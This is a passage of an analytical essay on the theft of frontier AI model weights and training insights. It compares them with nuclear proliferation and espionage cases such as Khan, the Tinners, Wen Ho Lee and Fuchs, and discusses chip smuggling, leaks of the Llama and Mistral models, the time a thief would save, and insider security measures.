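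Theft is therefore worth most to a government that has some chips but too few to train a comparable model. Once it has the weights, it can use each additional chip to run a better model than it could have built, which justifies paying smugglers more for chips. A larger stock of chips also makes the weights more worth stealing, because the thief can run more copies of the model.

Chips and stolen weights can also substitute for each other. A developer with plenty of chips can train its own model and has less need to steal one, so tighter chip controls may increase the temptation to steal weights. This is a stronger reason to improve the protection of weights when chip controls tighten than to relax the controls, since a rival with more chips would also get more out of any weights it stole.

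Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100 equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025, so it could run a stolen model without smuggled chips. Smuggled chips would mainly let it use the model more widely. A smaller country under sanctions, or a criminal group, might need smuggled chips to run a stolen model at all.

American regulators have sometimes covered model weights and chips in the same rule. A January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, covered access to the most advanced models and the large groups of chips that train them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The January 2026 rule on licensed chip sales to China also limits transfers of model weights, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

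### Renting computers abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing any. Megaspeed installed servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Epoch excludes such rentals from its smuggling estimate. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

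Rented computing defeats most of the checks that work on goods. The servers are where the paperwork says they are, so an inspector who counts them will find nothing wrong. Customs officers have no shipment to China to stop, because the customer sends its work and receives the results over a network. Pakistan could not have rented a European enrichment plant in the 1970s and taken the uranium it produced.

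It is also less clear that anyone is hiding anything, because Alibaba could rent from Megaspeed under its own name. Megaspeed's independence was in doubt, though, since Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security. With the factory in Northern Ireland, British officials also had to ask who was really behind a company that looked acceptable on paper.

Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained at the hearing about Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). By then, an American rule issued in November had barred China from renting large quantities of the chips it is not allowed to buy. The January rule had already required exporters to confirm that banned users would not get remote access to licensed chips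 (Morgan Lewis (2026), *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*). Both rules depend on data-centre owners knowing who their customers are, and resellers of Claude have shown little interest in finding out who theirs are.

A government that had stolen a frontier model would probably avoid running it on rented machines. Renting would mean copying the weights onto someone else's computers abroad, where the owner could cut off service and local police could seize the servers. Smuggled chips carry neither risk once they arrive. A group with no chips of its own might accept those risks for a short time.

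Stolen algorithmic insights are better suited to rented chips. A company that had obtained a rival's training method could use it to train its own model on rented chips, and the data centre's owner would see a customer training a model, which is a normal use of the chips.

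## When nuclear designs became computer files

Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with copied blueprints. By the time investigators broke up his network in 2003 and 2004, its members were storing centrifuge and weapon designs as computer files. Anyone with a file could send a perfect copy and keep the original, which makes these files the closest nuclear precedent for stolen model weights.

### The Tinner files

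Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Marco and Urs supplied the Khan network. Urs oversaw the work at SCOPE's factory in Malaysia. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized the family's papers and computers. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) describes more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files. The files included nuclear weapon designs that were smaller and more advanced than the one Khan had sold to Libya.

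Khan denied that he or Pakistan had anything to do with what was on the computers, according to Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*. But Albright writes that, in private, Pakistani officials were shocked to hear about the files because they realised the designs had to be their own country's.

Investigators never established how many copies existed. A senior official at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told Albright that other people were bound to have received the designs, and the Tinners would not say where else the designs were. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* mentions a report that the same design had turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The CIA had recruited the family as informants, most likely in 2003, but Albright believes they never told the CIA about the weapon designs.

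The IAEA encountered the same problem while investigating Libya. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which sums up nearly five years of that work, notes that much of the network's sensitive information "existed in electronic form, enabling easier use and dissemination", and calls it a serious concern that this included information on weapon design. The IAEA sealed the weapon documents that Libya handed over, but it could not seal copies it had not found. Members of the network had held a substantial amount of information on making a weapon, some of it more recent than a related document found in Iran.

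Older material was easier to check. In the 1980s, a different middleman supplied Libya with two boxes of microfiche showing designs for nuclear facilities. The numbers on the boxes were not consecutive, so inspectors suspected that others were missing. Copying a set of computer files leaves no such gap.

### Switzerland's own copies

In July 2006 the American attorney general told the Swiss justice minister that the Tinner evidence included plans for nuclear weapons. On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered officials to destroy everything they had seized from the family, including all copies. The Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, disclosed this on 23 May 2008 and said the aim was to keep the designs away from terrorists.

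Not everyone believed him. Crail quotes a diplomat who thought a country able to protect so many numbered bank accounts could guard a few CDs, and who suspected the government wanted to hide the family's work for Western intelligence. *Fall Tinner* (2009), by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der Eidgenössischen Räte, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, finds there was no specific threat when the cabinet made its decision and calls the destruction disproportionate. The United States had suggested giving the plans to a nuclear-armed state, which would have let Swiss prosecutors keep using them, but the cabinet never considered this.

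The destruction was also incomplete. On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case came across 39 forgotten binders of copies in his own office's archive, including 103 pages of weapon plans. According to the *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) of the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidgenössischen Räte, the police had copied the file for their own use in 2006 and offered to make a second set for the prosecutors, to save them the work. Staff accepted without telling the prosecutor and put the binders in the archive because they were short of space. Other copies had reached the courts through appeals.

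The committee thought that officials could have found the binders by tracing the paperwork carefully, so the failure to find them was partly negligence. Still, Switzerland had close to ideal conditions for finding them, because the copies were on paper, in a locked archive, in an office under orders to hand them over. Nobody had comparable powers over a computer file in Bangkok or Dubai.

Destroying the files also made it harder to find out where else the designs had gone. The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011) states that a magistrate recovered copies of some of the files but that others were permanently lost. None of the seized disks survived, and neither did investigators' exact copies of other disks, which might have held traces of earlier copying. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the justice ministry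 destroyed most of the rediscovered papers after the courts had convicted the Tinners. Public accounts differ on how much the binders held, and the Swissinfo article gives a figure of 58 pages of weapon information.

### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee was a scientist in the division of Los Alamos that designs nuclear weapons. In 1993 and 1994 he moved files from the laboratory's secure computer network to its open one and copied most of them onto nine portable tapes. He made a tenth tape in 1997. The files included programs that simulate how a weapon will behave and the data needed to run them. In *Statement for the Record* (2000), Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh put the total at the equivalent of 400,000 pages.

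These codes resemble model weights more closely than a blueprint does. A Los Alamos manager testified that they contained the results of about a thousand nuclear tests and that someone could install them on another computer centre's machines, though the holder would need somebody who knew how to use them. As with weights, a copy would have given its holder the product of decades of expensive work in a form that runs on a computer.

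Lee said he had made the tapes as backups. He pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts in September 2000. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, which also describes the information as not classified at the time. Reno and Freeh, however, wrote that the Department of Energy had assured them it was secret. Defence experts argued that much of it was already public, though they had not examined the tapes.

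The laboratory's computers had recorded the transfers, and *Final Report* (2000), by the Attorney General's Review Team, an internal Justice Department inquiry, found that the logs were available in 1994, when the FBI opened a preliminary inquiry into Lee. Los Alamos scientists would have recognised the file names as those of classified files. But the FBI did not search his computer until March 1999, partly because it wrongly believed it needed a court order. Until January 1999, the files were on the open network, where anyone with Lee's user number and password could have reached them over the internet.

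Investigators recovered some of the tapes from Lee's office, but seven were missing. Just before his guilty plea, Lee revealed he had made more copies, so 14 or more tapes could be missing. He told investigators he had thrown the tapes away, but the FBI searched a local landfill and did not find them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) concluded that agents could have recovered the tapes as late as December 1998, and that the full truth would probably never be known.

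### Why copying is so hard to undo

Los Alamos could keep using its codes every day while a copy sat on the open network. Because nothing was missing, only someone looking for signs of copying could have noticed. Lee's case shows that such signs may exist but can go unread for five years.

Finding one copy doesn't end the search either. Even if the FBI had recovered all ten of Lee's tapes, it would still have had to find out whether anybody had duplicated them. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapon data disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos and later turned up behind a photocopier. Baker and Hamilton reported in *Science and Security* that, even after the drives were found, it was unclear what had happened to them.

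This uncertainty makes the damage hard to measure. In March 1998 Lee connected to the open network from Taiwan and downloaded two unclassified files. The FBI could not tell from the logs whether he, or someone using his password, had taken classified files in the same way. A government must then either assume the worst, possibly spending years on expensive precautions against a leak that never happened, or assume that nothing was taken because there is no evidence of it.

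### Llama and the leaked Mistral model

AI developers have already lost control of some weights, though not those of a frontier model. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also pass parts of it to others, so Meta could not stop the spread by shutting down one server. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. Within days, a programmer had published software that could run the smallest model on a laptop.

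The next well-known leak came from a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed version of an old model, with a watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise its work. A watermark can help a company find out who leaked a model, but it can't bring the copies back. Mistral did not try to recover them, and Mensch only suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

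Both leaks became known quickly because the people responsible published the files. A thief who wanted the weights for private use would have had no reason to publish them. The public record of AI leaks therefore overrepresents the kind that is easiest to notice, and is poor evidence of how often people copy weights secretly.

### Mistral's source code

Attackers stole source code from Mistral in May 2026 by exploiting a weakness in its software supply chain. *Cyberattaque contre Mistral AI* (Durand, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the attack but said the code repositories involved were not critical. The hackers claimed to have 5 gigabytes of internal files and asked for $25,000. A month later, *Mistral AI menacé par une fuite de 450 dépôts privés* (Durand, 2026) reported that 450 private repositories were still at risk of publication.

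On 26 August, Australian police arrested two people aged 21 and 23. Police allege they were leading members of TeamPCP, a hacking group that had compromised more than a thousand organisations. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) lists Mistral among the group's victims.

Three weeks after the arrests, an advertisement for Mistral's source code appeared on a criminal forum. Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). The denial may well be correct, because the code on sale looked a lot like the code leaked in May (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). If it was the same code, the arrests had not taken it off the market, since police can arrest thieves without knowing who else has a copy.

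Another company, CrowdSec, whose business is detecting attacks, learned only when somebody told it on 16 September that its private source code had been leaked in May (CrowdSec, 2026).

### How frontier weights differ from these files

| Files | Approximate size | Who was supposed to have them |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's collection | 0.8 gigabytes | Two American weapons laboratories |
| Tinner files | Over 1 gigabyte | Nobody outside a weapons programme |
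| Mistral source code (2026) | 5 gigabytes, according to the hackers | Mistral |
| Leaked Mistral model (2024) | Under 50 gigabytes | Mistral and some early customers |
| Largest Llama model (2023) | About 130 gigabytes | Meta and approved researchers |
| Weights of a frontier model | A few terabytes | The developer and sometimes its cloud providers |

A two-terabyte weight file is about 2,500 times the size of Lee's collection, but its size is likely to protect it less as storage and networks improve. Lee needed ten tapes to hold data that would now fit on a phone. Size also does not stop further copying once the file has leaked, as the spread of Llama showed.

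Frontier weights are kept much more secret than either leaked model was. Meta had sent Llama to researchers at many institutions, any of whom could have passed it on, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its old model quite openly. The leaks show how fast weights can spread once they get out, but they are poor evidence of how easily someone could get a frontier model out of a company that restricts access to a few guarded servers.

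The leaked models were also less dangerous. OpenAI released the far more capable GPT-4 less than two weeks after the Llama leak, and in July 2023 Meta published Llama's successor for anyone to download. Neither leak caused a known disaster, but that is no reason to think it would be safe to leak a model that can break into well-defended networks. Fewer people have the chips to run a leaked frontier model, but those who do include the governments and large criminal organisations that a developer has most reason to fear.

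Stolen AI files lose value faster than weapon designs. CrowdSec said that most of its leaked code had changed significantly within four months, and a stolen model falls behind as developers release better ones. Khan could sell Libya a Chinese warhead design more than 30 years after China had tested it. But a stolen model keeps its abilities, such as finding flaws in software, when a better one appears, although defenders with a newer model may have repaired many of those flaws first.

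## How much the stolen material helped those who got it

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb four years after the original. Libya ordered a complete centrifuge plant from the Khan network but never had a working one. Both had obtained closely guarded secrets, so their results differed largely because of what each country still lacked.

A recipient could lack the design, the skill to use it, or the fissile material. Thieves can supply designs most easily, because a drawing fits in an envelope. Skill travels mainly with the people who have it. Producing the fissile material usually requires years of construction in the recipient's own country.

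### How much time Soviet spies saved

Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its first atomic bomb. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a review of the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet programme, estimates that without espionage the first Soviet bomb would have come in 1951 or 1952, which would make the saving roughly one and a half to three years.

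These figures rest on indirect evidence, because nobody can rerun the Soviet programme without its spies. American forecasts from the time give them some support. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that physicists concluded in 1946 that the Soviet Union would need about five years to build a bomb. It tested one in 1949. But the forecasters may also have underrated Soviet industry, and some were guessing wildly. Arthur Compton, who had run the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviet Union would need at least four more years and that 1970 would not surprise him.

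Soviet planners saw the 1949 test date as a failure. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had first aimed for 1947. He already had the spies' reports, but the project ran two years late, mostly because nuclear material was hard to get. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway explains that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. It found large deposits in its zone of Germany only in 1946, and later had to shut down its first plutonium reactor for a year. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

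A bomb design is of little use without plutonium, so the spies' design information could save time only if the design would otherwise have been ready later than the plutonium. It probably would have been, by at least some months. Los Alamos had abandoned one plutonium design in 1944 after discovering an unexpected property of the metal. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to measure, but they learned about the problem from Klaus Fuchs and could avoid a mistake that had lost the Americans months of work.

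In 1945 Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which may have saved them almost as much time as spying did. A colleague of Kurchatov's told Holloway that Kurchatov thought the find brought the first experimental reactor forward by a year. It may not have brought the bomb forward by as much, but a year is also the lower of the common estimates for the time saved by all the spying.

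The physicist Yakov Terletsky, who joined the intelligence department for atomic espionage after the war, found about 10,000 pages of stolen reports in its safes, most of them American, as quoted in *Notes on Dark Sun*. Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence had let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. But he could not tell most of them that the intelligence existed, so he suggested promising lines of research and they did the work themselves.

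The Soviet scientists redid all the work independently, which is the main reason Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the saving is hard to quantify. Repeating an experiment is still quicker when the person who chose it knows it will succeed, so the repetition reduces the saving but does not eliminate it.

The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme offers something close to a controlled comparison of work done with and without stolen material. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study whether one could be built, but gave the intelligence to only one of them. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist in the other group, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953. By then the Americans had calculated that the concept Fuchs described would not work and had dropped it, which shows that a thief can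 take a flawed design before its owner discovers the flaw.

One to two years is a reasonable but imprecise estimate of how much time the stolen material saved the Soviets on their first bomb. It could have saved well under a year if the plutonium supply was limiting the program's pace, or closer to three years if Soviet scientists would otherwise have repeated the American mistakes.

### Why drawings were not enough

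The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building a bomb depends so much on tacit knowledge that no set of documents contains everything needed. They write that if weapons design stopped and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

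The argument rests partly on how badly physicists underestimated the work of building the first atomic bomb. MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the argument, that in 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had expected to be simple.

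Copying the result was hard too. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists' newspaper summary of their research, points out that the Soviet copy took slightly longer to make than the original American bomb. Britain also began by trying to copy the American design, and it took longer than the Manhattan Project had, even though several of its scientists had worked on that design at Los Alamos.

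MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who by the 1980s had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion. The designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. They considered a prediction good if the measured explosion came within 25 per cent of it. This supports the Los Alamos manager's point that the programs on Wen Ho Lee's tapes needed a skilled user.

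Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds a case in which secrecy played no part. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, and gave its designers access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed. Dennis acknowledges that they were deliberately trying new designs and materials, so they might still have been able to copy an old one. But the failures show how little a full set of documents helped a talented group that had never built a bomb.

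The Soviet case is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it first appears, because so much of the four years went into obtaining uranium and plutonium, and because the copied bomb worked in its first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that a state willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Dennis concludes more modestly that missing skills rarely stop a determined programme but make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on.

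The need for tacit knowledge can also disappear over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. When it was new, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and now anyone trained to use the machine can run the reaction.

### Pakistan and Libya

Pakistan got Khan along with the stolen designs, and it had engineers who could learn from him. It still needed years of work and a great deal of European equipment before it could enrich uranium for weapons.

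China later gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two, according to press reports that Dennis treats with some caution. He thinks this did little to speed up the programme, because Pakistani scientists still had to learn how to build the weapon. If the reports are right, Pakistan had both a design and the material by about 1982 but still lacked some of the skill it needed. It did not test a bomb until 1998, but the date is weak evidence of its progress because a government can have political reasons to delay a test.

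Libya had money, and its supplier, Khan, promised almost everything else. But Dennis finds it unclear who in Libya could have used what Khan was selling. Its leader, Muammar Qadhafi, had already bought sophisticated Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Even with a complete plant, Libya would have depended on its supplier for the skills to run it and to build a weapon.

Libya's failure is not a clean test of how much skill matters, though, because Libya gave up its programme six years after first buying centrifuges, before the network had delivered all the parts. The American contractor's 1960 study had allowed eight years for a country with foreign help but little industry, so Libya was not late by that measure. It might have succeeded eventually, although its inability to assemble a single newer machine suggests it was a long way off.

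The political scientist Alexander Montgomery goes further and argues in *Stop Helping Me* that nuclear assistance can impede the programme that receives it. Libya shows how this might happen. A government that expects a finished plant has less reason to spend a decade training engineers. If the plant then arrives in pieces, or breaks down, the government has nobody who understands it.

On average, however, outside help seems to make success more likely. *Spreading Temptation*, an article in the journal *International Security*, examines more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Some may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, which would make the help look more effective than it was.

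Montgomery's claim is compatible with this pattern. People acquire tacit knowledge by training and working alongside specialists. Civil cooperation can involve years of this with foreign specialists, whereas buyers learn very little from a container of centrifuge parts.

### What a thief can do with weights and with insights

Stolen model weights already contain the results of the design, skill and expensive production that went into the model. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, for example in computer files. A weight file fits this definition. The people who trained the model had tacit knowledge, but a thief can use the model without most of it.

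The thief needs some engineering skill to run a very large model across many chips. But open-weight developers have published models of similar size, and the software for running them is widely available. In this respect, a frontier model is more like the DNA-copying machine than the first bomb. The model can also answer questions in ordinary language and write software, so it can help its new owner use it. The need for tacit knowledge therefore protects weights much less than it protected nuclear designs.

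An algorithmic insight is much less useful to a thief who cannot build on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its benefit to later models a "generative advantage", but only a recipient with computing power, data and engineers can get that benefit. The Soviet Union was in a comparably strong position in 1945, with physicists who could use the reports and a state willing to build the industry. A recipient in Libya's position would get little from a stolen training method, though it could sell the method to a better-equipped developer.

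Some insights require much less of the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that techniques applied after a model's main training are often cheap and fairly simple to use. A small team that could never afford to train an open-weight model itself could combine a stolen technique of this kind with a published one and get a more capable system.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give figures that allow a rough estimate of how much time insights save. Better methods raise efficiency roughly threefold a year, and frontier developers have increased the computing power they use for training about fivefold a year. Together, these make the effective computing power behind the best models grow about fifteenfold a year.

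If a thief stole a year's worth of insights, all of them new to the thief, and could use them all, the effect would be like having three times as many computers. A developer whose effective computing power grows fifteenfold a year would gain that factor of three in about five months, so the theft would bring such a thief's next models forward by roughly five months.

That is probably too generous for a close rival, which will have discovered many of the same methods itself or read about them. But the threefold figure stops at 2023, and a faster rate since then would make the insights worth more. The insights also lose their value when a rival makes the same discovery or a better method replaces the stolen one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

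### How much time a stolen model would save

The time saved by stealing weights is easier to estimate, because open-weight models show what a thief could have had without stealing. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap from benchmark scores. If Moonshot had stolen that closed model's weights that day, it would have saved about three months.

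The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. If spying saved one year, the Soviet Union would otherwise have needed five, so spying shortened the task by a fifth. If it saved two, it shortened a six-year task by a third. Three months is a much smaller saving, but AI developers make more progress in that time than a bomb program did. At fifteenfold growth a year, effective computing power about doubles in three months.

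Stealing an unreleased model would save more time. If the best unreleased model were another three months ahead of the best public one, the thief would save six months in total. The extra time depends on how long developers wait to release their strongest models, and Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a model more capable than any it sold. A developer that delays a release for safety therefore gives a thief more to gain, unless it protects the model better while it waits.

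Other measurements of the gap differ from Raschka's. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, compared with three months in an earlier measurement. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks the gap as it narrowed from nearly ten months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. A single release can also change the gap abruptly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the programmer Simon Willison reported that only one closed model scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index.

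The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares them on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look more capable than they are. A thief might therefore gain more from stealing a closed model than scores on public benchmarks suggest.

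The gap may be wider still in the abilities that worry governments most. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. His company competes with Chinese developers, and he was speaking about ten weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* predicted that the model would bring open-weight developers closer to the frontier than they had been since early 2025. Even so, a thief who wanted a model for hacking could save much more than the three months a general index implies.

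The three-month figure also depends on the open-weight model being public. Any group with enough chips can download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so stealing a frontier model would save a criminal gang roughly the same three months as it would save Moonshot. No government ever published a working bomb design that was only a few months behind the best. If open-weight developers stopped publishing their strongest models, a group that could not train its own would save far more time by stealing one.

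Rivals may be catching up partly through distillation. If the American agencies are right about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a rival without Claude's output would be further behind, and stealing the weights would save it more time. Three months would then be the time theft saves a rival that is already copying Claude more cheaply through distillation.

The calculation also leaves out what a customer can already do with a released model. Many people can rent the best public model today, so stealing it would save them no time. They would gain only freedom from the developer's control, though a government planning an attack might value that more than a three-month lead.

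A thief who steals only a model's weights saves development time once, and then has to steal again or learn to build models. The Soviet Union learned to build its own weapons, as Sakharov's work on the hydrogen bomb shows. Moonshot could also study a stolen model for clues to how its developer trained it, but a gang that only knew how to run the model would fall behind again within months.

A short lead can still matter a great deal if it comes at the right moment. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test. If the Soviets had first tested a bomb in 1951 or 1952, the United States would have entered the Korean War as the only country with nuclear weapons. Historians cannot say whether Stalin would then have supported the invasion. A stolen model that can find software flaws would matter most in the months before defenders fix them.

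## Secrecy, vetting and access limits inside the organisation

A lead of a few months is worth something only while the people who know the secret keep it. Their employer can limit what each of them learns, vet the people it trusts, and forbid anyone from handling the secret alone. The American nuclear weapons programme tried all three.

### Groves's rule and its critics

General Leslie Groves wrote in his memoirs that compartmentalisation, his rule that people should know only what their own job required, was "the very heart of security". More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its height, and most found out what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima. A Soviet agent who recruited a machine operator at Oak Ridge would have learned very little.

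The rule also limited one real spy, David Greenglass, who didn't know the physics behind the parts he saw.

It did much less to limit Klaus Fuchs, because the scientists designing the bomb could not work that way. Edward Condon, a physicist and Robert Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos, resigned in the spring of 1943 after about six weeks, telling Oppenheimer that the security policy meant doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back". Oppenheimer wanted his scientists to discuss one another's problems, and Groves reluctantly allowed a weekly meeting for this. Groves relied instead on fences, censored mail and the remote site to keep secrets in. Fuchs belonged to the theoretical division, so he could learn about much of the laboratory's most important work.

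Groves believed that his rule also made people concentrate on their own jobs. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described two cases in which it harmed their work. Workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in a way that risked a serious accident, because the army had not told them what made it dangerous, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain. At Los Alamos, young soldiers were doing calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the work was for. Feynman got permission to tell them, and he recalled that they then solved nine problems in three months, after solving three in the previous nine.

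Feynman told that story decades later, and part of the gain came from a better way of running the machines. But by his account, the soldiers worked out improvements themselves once they understood what the work was for.

Los Alamos tested a bomb 27 months after it opened. Stricter compartmentalisation would have left Fuchs with less to pass on, and might have reduced the one or two years that spying saved the Soviet programme. But it might also have delayed the American bomb until after the war.

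### Clearances and later checks

If the central scientists have to know a great deal, the employer needs to choose them carefully. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its scientists, including Fuchs. MI5 had a report from the 1930s that Fuchs was a communist, but gave it little weight.

After the war, the United States had far more background checks to do than it could handle. Former senator Warren Rudman's review of the weapons laboratories for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) found that a new head of security inherited more than 13,000 unfinished checks in 1947. Forty years later, according to the review, the backlog had passed 120,000.

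The laboratories made this worse by requesting clearances that nobody needed. One laboratory had given more than 2,000 employees access to nuclear weapons data although their work did not involve classified information. Some people got clearances to shorten the walk from their car to their office. Every unnecessary clearance took investigators' time and increased the number of people who could take something.

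An employer can also learn little from a first check about what someone will do years later, as Khan's case showed. American rules provided for repeat checks, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that officials held renewals to a lower standard than new applications. Someone under FBI investigation as a suspected spy could sometimes get a clearance renewed.

The American armed forces keep a closer watch on the people who handle nuclear weapons. Supervisors and doctors report heavy drinking, debts, illness or erratic behaviour, and a commander can take a person off the work at once. These checks are good at finding people with serious personal problems. Fuchs was sober, hard-working and well liked, and would probably have passed them for years.

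Looking harder for spies also produces many false alarms. The US National Academy of Sciences gave an example in its 2003 review of lie-detector tests for the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories. If ten of 10,000 employees were spies and examiners set the test to catch eight of them, about 1,600 innocent people would fail even a fairly accurate test. Investigators would then have to examine about 200 people for each spy they found. An AI company that uses software to flag suspicious behaviour has the same problem, because very few of its staff are thieves.

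### Requiring a second person

Under a two-person rule, an organisation does not have to decide who is trustworthy. The American armed forces require at least two authorised people to be present with a nuclear weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

If one employee in a thousand would steal, there is a one-in-a-million chance that two employees picked at random both would. A two-person rule gives weaker protection than this in practice, because thieves don't pick their partners at random and colleagues like to be helpful. Khan got staff at FDO to photograph centrifuge drawings for him just by asking. A second person adds security only if they are willing to object and their managers will listen.

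The two-person rule can also protect computer files. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator for the US National Security Agency, copied a huge number of secret documents and gave some to journalists. The agency then began requiring two people for certain tasks that its system administrators had done alone. A similar rule at Los Alamos would have forced Wen Ho Lee to explain to a colleague why he was moving weapon codes to an open network.

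Requiring a second person adds a salary and some delay each time, so the two-person rule is practical only for a few well-defined actions, such as copying a guarded file. It could not have stopped Fuchs from remembering what he had heard in a meeting.

### The Rudman review

In March 1999 President Bill Clinton asked Rudman's panel to examine security at the weapons laboratories, after reports that China had obtained American warhead secrets. The panel interviewed more than 100 people in 90 days. It concluded that the Department of Energy had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever seen.

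The weapons laboratories were much better at keeping strangers out than at protecting against people who were allowed inside. They had fences and cameras, and Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for each armed guard. But annual visits by foreign scientists to the main laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900 between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, while spending on counter-intelligence fell almost every year. Some losses had nothing to do with the guards, such as the thousands of classified documents that the laboratories could not find.

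The department's own inspectors had also warned it in 1986 that a user at one weapons laboratory could move a classified file from the secure part of the computer system to the open part without anyone noticing. Lee did much the same thing at Los Alamos seven years later.

Rudman's panel blamed the Energy Department's structure and culture more than any missing rule. One laboratory, Sandia, had answered to nine security offices. There had been nine energy secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for the secretary behind it to leave. In February 1998 President Clinton ordered changes to counter-intelligence, but the department took more than a year to send the laboratories a plan for carrying them out. When the panel finished in June 1999, an employee could still copy weapon secrets onto a tape and walk out with it.

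The review is good evidence that the defences were weak, but much poorer evidence of how much anyone stole, which the panel thought might be impossible to know. The panel also pointed to NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as proof that good science and decent security can coexist. That comparison is loose, because neither agency designs nuclear warheads.

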